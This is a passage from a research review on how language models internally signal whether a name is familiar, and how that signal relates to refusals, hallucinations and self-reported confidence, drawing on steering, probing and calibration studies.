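The best scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9. One of the chosen latents is active for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the other for the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine". The second also responds to "Michael Joordan", so a single extra letter can make a famous name count as unfamiliar. The team also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, these activated the "unknown" latents more often and the "known" latents less often. Such signals may track knowledge of facts or only of names, but either way they could affect whether a model answers.

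### Declining by default in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how a signal of this kind might work in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs from 30 million features, which are similar to latents. They used it to map how features strengthen or weaken one another, then tested the map by changing the same features in the original model.

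One test used the name Michael Batkin, which the model does not recognise. The model completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When it was asked in a conversation which sport he plays, its reply was an apology that it could find no record of him. Some features still promoted the name of a sport in the conversation, but a group that the researchers call "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly.

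These "can't answer" features are on by default because they receive input from features that are active in practically any conversation with the assistant. Something has to turn them off before the model answers. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, strengthen them further.

When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess, instead of declining. When they weakened these features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave a reply such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

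The other two cases involve real researchers. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of Lindsey's team, the model replied that it could not confidently name one. The "known answer" features were inactive, and strengthening them made the model hallucinate. When asked the same question about Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write.

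Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly inhibited them, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually declined. This is an example of the mid-frequency hypothesis. The model recognised the name well enough to answer, but it named a plausible paper that Karpathy had not written. Koriat and Levy-Sadot's students made a similar mistake when a famous name led them to bet on answers they did not know.

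Karpathy's case does not quite fit Anthropic's plain-language account, which attributes such errors to names that Claude recognises without knowing anything else about the person. He is not obscure, and the model associated him with deep learning, which is probably why it chose a deep-learning paper. The case suggests that the "known answer" features respond largely to the person, even when the question is about a fact that the model cannot recall. If so, a question about an obscure part of a famous person's life could also trigger this kind of hallucination.

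Lindsey and colleagues had to change features by large amounts, relative to their normal activity, to get interesting effects. They predicted that activating the "unknown name" features would make the model decline the question about Jordan, but it did not. They think they have found only part of the mechanism. They report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are the successes. The Karpathy case shows that a familiar name can cause a hallucination in this way, but one question is little evidence of how often this happens.

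### Pushing models to answer or decline

In a steering experiment, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. The model normally declined some of them. When they added the direction of the "unknown" latent to its hidden states, it declined nearly all of them. Adding the direction of the "known" latent made it decline slightly less often than normal. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

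The team also removed the signal by changing the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction **d**. They replaced each relevant weight matrix W with W − W**d**ᵀ**d**, and the model then declined far less often. This complements the steering result because the model's behaviour changed without an unnaturally large push. However, the edit applies to every layer and every token, so it could also disrupt other computations that use the same direction.

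The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any training to decline. Their latents still affect the chat model, which suggests that the later training used a distinction the model had already learned.

The same latents also affect recall. The attention heads that extract facts attend more to a name when the entity is known. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even for known entities, while adding the "known" direction increased it. So when a model treats a name as unfamiliar, it may retrieve less about it as well as withhold facts it has already found.

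Brzezinka ran a similar experiment on Gemma-4-12B, a newer and larger model, with 42 well-known Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. He subtracted the average hidden state for the obscure and invented athletes from the average for the well-known ones. This gave him a direction from unfamiliar to familiar, which he added to or subtracted from the hidden states at layer 30. These are the shares of questions the model declined:

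| Athletes | No push | Pushed towards familiar | Pushed towards unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

Refusals for the obscure and invented athletes together fell from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies instead. Without a push, the model declined more often for real obscure athletes than for invented ones, but with 42 names in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

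Brzezinka's pushes were much smaller than Ferrando's. He set their length to α‖*h*‖/√3840, where ‖*h*‖ is the length of the hidden state and 3,840 is how many numbers it contains. The push that made the model decline every question about well-known athletes had α = −24, so it was about 39% as long as the hidden state. The push that eliminated refusals had α = 8, or about 13%. Random pushes of the same length never caused a refusal, and strong random pushes reduced the output to nonsense, so the effect depends on the direction.

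The model also seems to have a separate signal closer to the output. Brzezinka found another direction at layer 44 by comparing unfamiliar names the model had declined to answer about with those it had answered about. Pushing against this direction cut refusals for unfamiliar names from 73% to 36%. Pushing along it hardly increased them and had no effect on well-known names. The two directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.14. The experiment did not trace a connection between them, though familiarity in the middle layers could plausibly influence a later decision about whether to decline.

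The experiment covers one model and one kind of entity. Brzezinka measured the effect on the same athletes he had used to calculate the directions, which may exaggerate the effect. He also changed the hidden states throughout the answer, not only while the model was reading the question. He acknowledges that the results therefore show that the familiarity direction can control refusals, but not that the model's own reading of a name controls them.

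If questions about real and invented entities are worded differently, a direction calculated from them may partly reflect the wording. To avoid this, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used pairs of questions that differed only in the name, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the fictional *Starlight Reverie*. They calculated a direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others in Qwen3-4B. Adding it in the middle layers made the model decline more often, even when the question was about a real entity, and subtracting it made the model decline less often. Matched questions also gave a more effective direction than unmatched ones.

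Itai and colleagues calculated similar directions for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests. Each direction also affected refusals of the other kinds, so they seem to share a component. A direction that makes a model decline questions about invented novels may therefore be partly a general direction for declining. This makes it harder to conclude from steering alone that a model is responding to whether a name is familiar.

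### Do models use the signal without a push?

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this directly for Ferrando's two latents. They reproduced the strong effect of steering with the "unknown" latent, but only when they pushed the latent beyond the values it takes in ordinary text. Within the normal range, changing it barely affected how often Gemma 2 2B declined.

Their main test pairs a question about an unknown entity with the same kind of question about a known one. They copy the latent's value from the unknown entity's question into the known entity's question, and measure how much of the normal difference in refusals this reproduces:

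strength = (refusal rate after copying − normal refusal rate for known entities) / (normal refusal rate for unknown entities − normal refusal rate for known entities).

Suppose a model declines 80% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of questions about known ones. If copying the latent's value raises the rate for known entities to 17%, the strength is 7/70, or 0.1. A strength of 1 would mean that the latent accounts for the whole difference. Che and Li found that each of Ferrando's latents accounts for only a small fraction of it.

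They also tried copying the other way, to see whether removing the signal for an unknown name makes the model answer. In a third test, they disturbed an earlier layer and checked whether restoring the signal afterwards also restored the model's behaviour. To check that their method could detect a real effect at normal values, they applied it to a direction for refusing instructions and found an effect.

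Familiarity may be spread over many latents, each of which matters little, so Che and Li also tested the whole difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this difference into questions about known entities had a strong effect, but removing it from questions about unknown entities had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing it had more effect than copying it. Restoring it after a disturbance had little effect in either model.

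The Gemma results fit the idea that the model declines only when several signals are present together. Removing one signal would prevent a refusal, but adding or restoring one would not be enough to cause it. The Llama results are harder to explain. If Llama had several interchangeable signals, removing one would make little difference, as Che and Li found, but restoring one should have worked better than it did.

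These results weaken the claim that Ferrando's latents control refusals in normal use, but they don't rule out a role for familiarity. Che and Li changed each latent at one place, whereas Ferrando and colleagues' edit to the weights removed a direction from the whole model, which may be why it had a larger effect. Gemma-4-12B also provides some evidence for a role for familiarity without any steering. Among well-known athletes, a familiarity measure calculated from the model's hidden states separated those it declined to answer about from the rest with an AUROC of 0.955. Among obscure and invented athletes, the AUROC was only about 0.6, so something else must largely determine which of those questions it declines.

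Other work also finds that detecting an unfamiliar name is different from controlling a refusal. Che and Li cite a study in which the directions for spotting invented entities can differ from those for causing refusals. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a similar gap between detection and steering in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, though most of its experiments used only 20 to 55 questions per condition.

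### Models that answer by default

Declining is not the default in every model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. On 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, it was wrong two thirds of the time and never declined. When asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong actor.

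In this model, a recent date rather than an unfamiliar fact seems to trigger refusals. Kazei also searched the 32,768 latents of a sparse autoencoder and found one that promotes the usual opening of a refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff", but none that marks wrong answers in general. He concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and has to switch to declining, the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. The lack of a latent for wrong answers is weak evidence, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states. However, the refusal counts also support his conclusion.

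His steering results show that a refusal can depend very little on knowledge. He took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and pushed its hidden states towards refusal just before it began to reply. When the push was almost as large as the hidden state itself, 97% of the replies began with a word typical of refusals, but only 30% were refusals. In the rest, the model went on to give an answer. Making the model start with such a word, without changing its hidden states, also produced refusals about a third of the time. The push therefore seems to work by changing the first word, after which the model continues as it normally would.

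Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the model had not been withholding facts it knew. Of the answers that were originally correct, 93% stayed correct. Whether the model knows a fact therefore appears largely separate from whether it starts to answer. Gemma 2 2B was easier to steer, and a very strong push turned 87% of its wrong answers into refusals. Pushes no larger than the hidden state turned 30 to 40% into refusals, compared with 3 to 20% for pushes in random directions.

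Brzezinka's refusal counts differ widely between models. Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B each gave 1,600 answers about Polish entities, a quarter of them about names he had invented, and never declined. A probe could still distinguish real names from invented ones in all three models. Gemma-4-12B declined 44% of the time when asked about real entities and 62% of the time when asked about invented ones.

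Gemma-4's refusals also depend heavily on the kind of entity. It declined in 52 to 64% of its answers about real athletes, writers and musicians, but in only 3% of those about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a policy of caution about people, in addition to any effect of familiarity. A false biography can harm someone in a way that a false description of a town usually can't, so developers have a reason to train models this way. Because of this difference in refusals, the same model could show the peak that the mid-frequency hypothesis predicts for people but not for cities.

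A model may not decline a question even when it has a clear signal that the question has no answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on the middle layers separates answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, yet the model declines only about a quarter of the unanswerable ones. Many of those questions are subjective, hypothetical or about the future, so the problem is broader than failing to detect an unfamiliar name. By contrast, among Kazei's questions about recent events, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of those it did not answer correctly. Kazei therefore groups it with Claude, but refusing questions about recent years does not show that it declines when a name is unfamiliar.

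The default probably depends on how a model is trained after its initial training on text. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers tested what the model knew and generated refusals for questions it had confidently answered wrongly. He found no equivalent in the Qwen3 report. Training on more text does not seem to be enough to make a model decline. After extra training on Polish text, PLLuM-12B's hidden states reflected the popularity of Polish entities more closely, but the model still never declined to answer.

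## Does the familiarity signal show what the model knows, or only that a name is known?

When a language model processes a name, its hidden states differ according to how familiar the name is, and in some models this difference can affect whether the model answers. A signal that tracked only whether the name had appeared in training would be the same for Tobias Renn, the imaginary potter, as for a film star. A signal that tracked how much the model had learned about each person would be weaker for Renn. The most useful signal would also depend on the question, so it would be strong for the town where Renn exhibited but weak for his birthplace.

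### Predicting how much a model knows about an entity

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to predict how well a model would answer questions about an entity without asking it any. They collected an average of 5.3 questions for each of 3,472 entities and recorded the share that each model answered correctly. Pythia 12B, for example, got 67% of the 12 questions about George Washington right.

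For the prediction, they gave the model only the text "This document describes George Washington". They took the hidden states at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model, and averaged them into one vector **z** after rescaling. The probe then computed

predicted accuracy = σ(**θ** · **z**),

where **θ** is a list of learned weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusted the weights to bring the output close to the model's actual accuracy, which for Washington was 0.67.

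On entities that the probes had not been trained on, predicted accuracy correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 in six models, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. This comparison favors the probes because Gottesman and Geva used raw view totals, and a few pages get enormous numbers of views. When they used a logarithmic scale, page views almost matched the probe in one test, on biographies written by the model Vicuna 13B (0.65 against 0.66), but the probes still did better in all the others.

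Another experiment shows that the probes track more than fame. When Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, the probe's scores for those entities rose, while scores for others tended to fall. The training did not make the entities more famous, but it gave the model both more information about them and more exposure to their names. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the scores rose because the model had learned more facts or because it had seen the names more often.

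Zhong and colleagues found a similar signal for academic papers in two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2. The hidden state at the last token of the question predicted about 60% of the variation in the logarithm of a paper's citation count, compared with 13% for the title alone. The models made fewer errors in the author lists of papers with higher predicted citation counts. The team estimates that the internal signal accounts for 67% of the link between citations and errors in Qwen3 and 52% in Mistral.

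Those percentages come from a statistical model, and they would be too high if the signal were only correlated with whatever helps the models recall authors. An intervention gives better evidence that the signal matters. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding direction in the hidden states, the models made more mistakes about papers whose authors they otherwise named correctly. Suppressing random directions had less effect.

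A familiar name also seems to bring particular facts into the hidden states. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, subtracted the hidden states of two similar prompts and converted the difference into a ranking of words. When he compared Nikola Tesla with a made-up inventor, Tesla's side of the ranking included "alternating" and "electric", while the other side contained only pieces of the made-up name. The small model Phi-2 confidently gave heights for both Mount Cook and the non-existent Mount Silverhorn, but only Mount Cook brought up words such as "volcano" and "climbers". These are a few hand-picked examples from one model, so they illustrate the idea more than they establish it.

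### Degrees of familiarity

In his first study, which covered four Bielik models, Brzezinka found that recognising a name and knowing about the entity it refers to improve at very different rates as models grow. He measured how evenly activity was spread across the neurons of an MLP at the end of the question, which requires no trained probe. This measure separated famous entities from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95, even in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters). It separated famous entities from real but obscure ones about as well, so it was not just detecting made-up names.

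The models' answers were much less impressive. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of 42 famous athletes and counted the athletes for whom all five were correct. There were none for the smallest model, then 2, 10 and 19 as the models grew to 11 billion parameters. More lenient grading gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smaller models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. (Some failures under the strict grading were only answers cut off by a length limit.)

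Telling a national hero from an invented person is easy, so near-perfect accuracy at it cannot show whether the signal tracks degrees of familiarity. For his second study, Brzezinka therefore used the Polish entities from ten bands of page views. He trained a probe on each of twelve models to separate the most viewed 30% of real entities from invented ones. Then he checked whether the probe's score rose with page views among the real entities.

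| Models | Training in Polish | Rank correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik (four sizes) | From the start | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM (three sizes) | Added to existing models | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 (two sizes) | No special emphasis | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 (three sizes) | No special emphasis | About 0 to 0.11 |

Training in Polish probably explains the pattern. PLLuM-12B is Mistral NeMo with additional training on Polish text, and its correlation is 0.28, compared with 0.10 for Mistral NeMo. PLLuM-8B, which was built from Llama 3.1 8B, reaches 0.36, compared with 0.19 for the original. The models in each pair have the same architecture, size and tokenizer, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison between families, of which there are only four. Size cannot explain the pattern, since Qwen3 barely improved between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters.

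In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the signal for Polish names seems nearly binary. The probes can detect that a writer is real, but their scores hardly depend on how well known the writer is. There may still be degrees of familiarity that Polish page views do not capture.

Even the highest correlation, 0.57, leaves much of the variation unexplained. Brzezinka found an average correlation of 0.75 in a pilot with his earlier lists, but those lists contained only famous and very obscure entities. Leaving out moderately known entities makes a correlation look stronger, as in Mozafari and colleagues' comparison of page views with training text.

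The score also helped to predict wrong answers in Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, even after Brzezinka adjusted for page views and entity type. In Bielik-11B, however, it predicts whether an entity exists (AUROC 0.934) much better than whether the model's answers are right (0.764). In Qwen3-14B the order is reversed (0.859 for existence and 0.914 for correctness), but the second figure is imprecise because the model gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of 240 entities.

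### Could the probes be reading something else?

A probe could succeed by detecting something other than familiarity, such as the wording of the question. To test the effect of wording, Brzezinka kept each Polish name but changed the words around it from Polish to English, so that "Kim jest" became "Who is". In six models, probes trained on questions in one language kept 96 to 101% of their AUROC on questions in the other.

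Those probes had already been trained on the same names in the other language. When Brzezinka tested them on new names, retention was still 98 to 100% in the four Bielik models but only 74 to 93% in the two Gemma-4 models. So the signal depends little on the question's language in Bielik and somewhat more in Gemma-4. The names stayed Polish throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether the signal would be as strong for translated names.

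Spelling is a more serious concern. Brzezinka matched real and invented names for length in tokens, but invented names can still contain unusual combinations of letters. He trained a simple classifier on the letters alone, and it separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.786. The probes on the largest model in each family scored between 0.859 and 0.934, so they detected something beyond what this classifier found in the spelling, though spelling may account for much of their success. Spelling is less of a problem for the correlations with page views, because those compare only real names.

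### When a true and a false answer have the same source

Gottesman and Geva's probe gives George Washington a single score based only on his name. The score may correctly predict that Pythia will get a third of the questions about him wrong, but it cannot show which ones. To detect a particular false answer, researchers need a signal that also depends on the question.

Barack Obama lived and worked in Chicago for many years, and a great many texts mention him and the city together. A model that has learned this association can use it to answer correctly that he taught law in Chicago. It may use the same association to answer that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call the second answer an associated hallucination. (Their own example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago, which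 he did not, so the association can evidently mislead people too.)

They contrast this with a model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". This is an unassociated hallucination, because the model has learned nothing useful about her and picks a city that would suit almost any name. Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states show whether a model is recalling something about an entity, not whether its answer is true. If they are right, hidden states should reveal the mistake about Johnston but not the one about Obama.

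Obama's birthplace is only an illustration. In the experiment, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B completed 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. The researchers chose these facts because each has a single answer that is hard to guess. Neither model had the option of declining.

To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention from the name to the last token of the sentence, so that the model had to predict the next word without information from the name. They then measured how much its predictions changed. If *P* is the set of probabilities before blocking, *Q* the set afterwards and *M* the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

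JS = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*).

The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. In an invented example, a model might give Obama's birthplace as Chicago with 80% probability, Honolulu with 10% and anywhere else with 10%. If blocking his name changes these to 10%, 10% and 80%, the divergence is 0.45. For Johnston, the probability of Portland might fall only from 20% to 10%, which gives a divergence of 0.01.

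Cheang and colleagues classed a wrong answer as an associated hallucination if its divergence was higher than the average among correct answers, and as an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its wrong answers were associated.

This threshold is strict because many correct answers must fall below the average, and a wrong answer that relied on the name as much as they did would count as unassociated. The 16% therefore probably underestimates how often the model's mistakes draw on something it has learned about the person.

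### Which people attract which mistakes?

The researchers also divided the people into three groups by page views. They report the percentages for the least and most popular groups. The middle row here follows from their totals if the three groups are the same size:

| Popularity | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Middle (calculated) | About 29% | About 19% | About 52% |
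| High | 52% | 14% | 34% |

If the groups differ in size, the middle figures change, but the share of associated hallucinations would still be higher in the middle than at the top unless the low group contained less than about a fifth of the questions. Associated hallucinations therefore probably peak for moderately known people. This is plausible because a model has few associations to draw on for an obscure person and is more likely to have learned the right fact about a famous one.

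Only one kind of mistake seems to peak at middling popularity, and it is the hardest kind to detect. This is not the peak that the mid-frequency hypothesis predicts, because these models always answered. Their total share of wrong answers falls steadily as popularity rises, from 95% to about 71% and then 48%.

### Detecting the two kinds of hallucination

The researchers had used attention to sort the mistakes, so attention from the name unsurprisingly mattered more for associated hallucinations. They therefore looked for other similarities between associated hallucinations and correct answers. Corrupting the hidden states at the name strongly affected both, but affected unassociated hallucinations much less.

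The hidden states at the last token showed the same division. In the early layers, they were all very similar because the sentences have the same form. Information about each person then made the states diverge among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, and by layer 25 the average cosine similarity between sentences had fallen to about 0.2 in each group. Among unassociated hallucinations, it was still about 0.5.

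Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several detectors could separate correct answers from each kind of hallucination. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested it on 200 of each. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Information used | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
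| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Neither the probability of the answer nor the person's popularity detects associated hallucinations better than guessing. The model is as confident in these mistakes as in its correct answers. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agree works somewhat better, scoring 0.62, compared with 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations.

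The best result for associated hallucinations, 0.69, is still clearly above chance, so the hidden states contain some information that distinguishes these hallucinations from correct answers, though too little to rely on.

The same problem arose when the researchers tried to teach Llama to decline. They trained it on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, each replaced with a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers, left unchanged. Afterwards, the model declined 82% of new questions that would have led to unassociated hallucinations. It declined only 28% of those that would have led to associated ones, close to the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly.

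Training the model directly on associated hallucinations hardly helped. It then declined 33% of new questions that led to associated hallucinations and 23.5% of those that led to unassociated ones. Students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study had a similar difficulty with deceptive questions. They were free to skip these questions but often answered them because the wrong answer felt right.

### How common facts displace rarer ones

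A model that gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago may well have been trained on many texts that correctly give it as Honolulu. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* that a common fact can displace a rarer one that shares most of its words. For example, when they asked a Qwen model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The words "machine learning" and "famous" led the model to his name, and "African" had too little influence to rule him out.

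To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers trained models from scratch on artificial sentences made of randomly chosen tokens. Each dataset contained a common pattern and a rare one that differed in only part of their wording but led to different answers. The ratio of common to rare ranged from 2:1 to 100:1. Every training sentence was "true" by design, so any false answer had to come from how the model learned.

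They measured displacement as

*R* = (rate of giving the common answer to the rare question) / (rate of giving the common answer to the common question).

A model that recalls the common answer correctly 90% of the time, and also gives it to 45% of the rare questions, has an *R* of 0.5. If *P* is the ratio between the two patterns, the results fitted

*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀),

where α and *P*₀ are constants. Each tenfold increase in the ratio therefore adds the same amount to *R*. The rate also rose when the part of the question that the two patterns shared was longer than the part that set them apart. Formulas fitted to the artificial data predicted the hallucination rates of models that the team fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, with an average error of 8% of the actual rate.

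On this account, hallucination depends on how often one fact appears relative to another, not on how rare either is. A thousand sentences about Obama's birth in Honolulu may not be enough for a model to get his birthplace right if a hundred thousand link him with Chicago. This would explain why associated hallucinations occur even with very famous names.

Zhang and colleagues also found more displacement in larger models. That seems to conflict with the Bielik results, where larger models gave more correct answers, but Zhang's artificial sentences contain almost nothing except competing patterns. In ordinary training, a larger model also learns more of the rare facts, and this may easily outweigh the extra competition.

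Displaced facts are often still in the model. The team developed a method that finds the neglected word in a question, runs the question again with that word masked, and favours answers that the word makes more likely:

score = log *p*(answer | full question) − log *p*(answer | question with the word masked).

The answer "Bengio" would lose most of its score, because it is likely with or without the word "African". This adjustment raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% on a test made from the artificial sentences.

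### Popular wrong answers

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked for the same tendency in questions about real entities. They asked models who directed a film, who performed a song, or where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it, and the association between two entities by how many Wikipedia articles mention both.

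About 40 to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, depending on the subject, were more popular than the right answer. About 20 to 40% appeared more often than the right answer alongside the entity in the question. Ni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers lean towards popular and strongly associated entities.

The first figure is less striking than it sounds, because an answer picked at random would be more popular than the right one about half the time. The tendency to give a more popular answer is clear for birthplaces but not for directors. For basketball players, the median wrong birthplace had 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the right one. ChatGPT seems to have reused a small set of well-known cities, since only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct. For films, the median wrong director had only 5 language editions, compared with 21 for the right one.

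The evidence about confidence is stronger. ChatGPT's confidence in its wrong answers about films and songs rose with the number of articles that mentioned both the answer and the entity in the question. The correlations were 0.50 and 0.66 after adjusting for the popularity of the answer and the entity. They were lower in the other models, between 0.14 and 0.46. For basketball players there was hardly any relationship, probably because few articles mention a player together with any particular city.

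We would expect this if associated hallucinations come from the same process as correct recall, because a strong association should make a model confident whether or not it fits the question. But the data are only correlations, and the researchers used Wikipedia as a substitute for training text they could not inspect.

The same counts can help catch mistakes. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether an answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.84 when it used only the model's confidence and 0.88 when it also used the number of shared articles. Correct answers about films typically appeared with the film in nine articles, and wrong answers in two.

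The researchers also report that using popularity data cut the models' average confidence in wrong answers from 77% to 25%. Most of that improvement did not need popularity data, since rescaling the models' confidence to match their past accuracy alone brought the figure down to 31%.

### Do hidden states show whether an answer is true?

Cheang and colleagues' conclusion challenges several years of research. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to predict from a model's hidden states whether a statement was true. Hadas Orgad and colleagues extended this work in 2025. According to Brzezinka, they found that information about truthfulness is concentrated in the answer's tokens, but that probes trained on one dataset fail to generalise to others.

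Studies may disagree partly because they include different kinds of mistakes. In Cheang and colleagues' data, 84% of Llama's wrong answers were unassociated. Their best probes had an AUROC of 0.93 on these and 0.69 on the rest, so a detector that did equally well on each kind would have an overall AUROC of 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69, or about 0.89. A reader who saw only the overall figure could reasonably conclude that hidden states show whether an answer is true, even though the detector mostly recognised cases in which the model had nothing to recall.

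That would also help explain why probes fail on new datasets. If hidden states marked true answers in one consistent way, a probe trained on questions about films should work fairly well on questions about capital cities. A probe that had learned to detect missing knowledge would do well or badly depending on how many of the mistakes in each dataset came from missing knowledge. But probes could also fail because hidden states mark true answers differently for different kinds of questions.

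Brzezinka's famous athletes offer another test. All of them are familiar, so a signal of familiarity alone should not separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. His measure of how activity was spread across neurons did this no better than the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer. A trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 in the largest model, which seems to support Orgad's view. But the results varied greatly with the model and the grading standard, and in one case the probe scored below the threshold for ruling out chance. The test also included only 42 athletes, so the high score is at most suggestive.

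The strongest reason to keep the question open is that the two sides examined different tokens. Cheang and colleagues' probes read hidden states at the name and at the token from which the model predicts its answer. Orgad and colleagues found the most information in the answer's own tokens. Once "Chicago" is part of the text, later layers can combine it with "Obama" and "born", and may detect that the three do not fit together. GPT-4o could also recognise author lists that it could not produce, which suggests that a model can sometimes judge an answer better than it can generate one.

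The difference between a signal before the answer and one after it resembles the difference between the feeling of knowing and the feeling of rightness. Even if the signal is weak before the answer, a probe might still detect one once the answer is in the text. To test this, researchers could train a probe on answer tokens for one kind of fact, such as spouses, and test it on associated hallucinations about another, such as birthplaces.

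## How accurately do models judge their own knowledge when asked?

Researchers can look for signs of knowledge in a model's hidden states, but most users can only ask the model how sure it is. A model that judged its own knowledge accurately would report high confidence when asked where a film star was born and low confidence when asked the same about Tobias Renn, the imaginary potter.

### Calibration and discrimination

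A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Separately, it discriminates well if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which AUROC measures.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

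ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|,

where *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. An ECE of zero is perfect.

A hypothetical model answers ten questions. It is 90% confident in five answers, three of which are correct, and 60% confident in the other five, two of which are correct. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.25. There are 25 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in nine pairs, lower confidence in four, and equal confidence in 12. If each tie counts as half, the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25, or 0.6.

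Other confidence levels for ten answers, five of them correct, give very different results:

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for five answers (three correct), 60% for five (two correct) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 60% and 40% for the same two groups | 0 | 0.60 |
| 50% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 99% for the five correct answers, 98% for the five wrong ones | 0.495 | 1.00 |

A model that is 50% confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated here, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers to trust. The model in the last row is far too confident, yet a cut-off between 98% and 99% would catch all its mistakes.

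This happened in practice when Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, applied an existing method for improving calibration to a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its ECE fell from 0.733 to 0.021, but its AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.64, because the model had mostly learned to be less confident overall.

### Asking the model

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. This works even when the developer keeps the model's internal numbers private.

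Another way is to ask the model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and read the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next token. If these are 0.30 and 0.10, the confidence is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75. Researchers can also ask the model whether its answer is true after it has given one, which is closer to testing a feeling of rightness than a feeling of knowing. A third method is to have the model answer the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, without asking it about itself.

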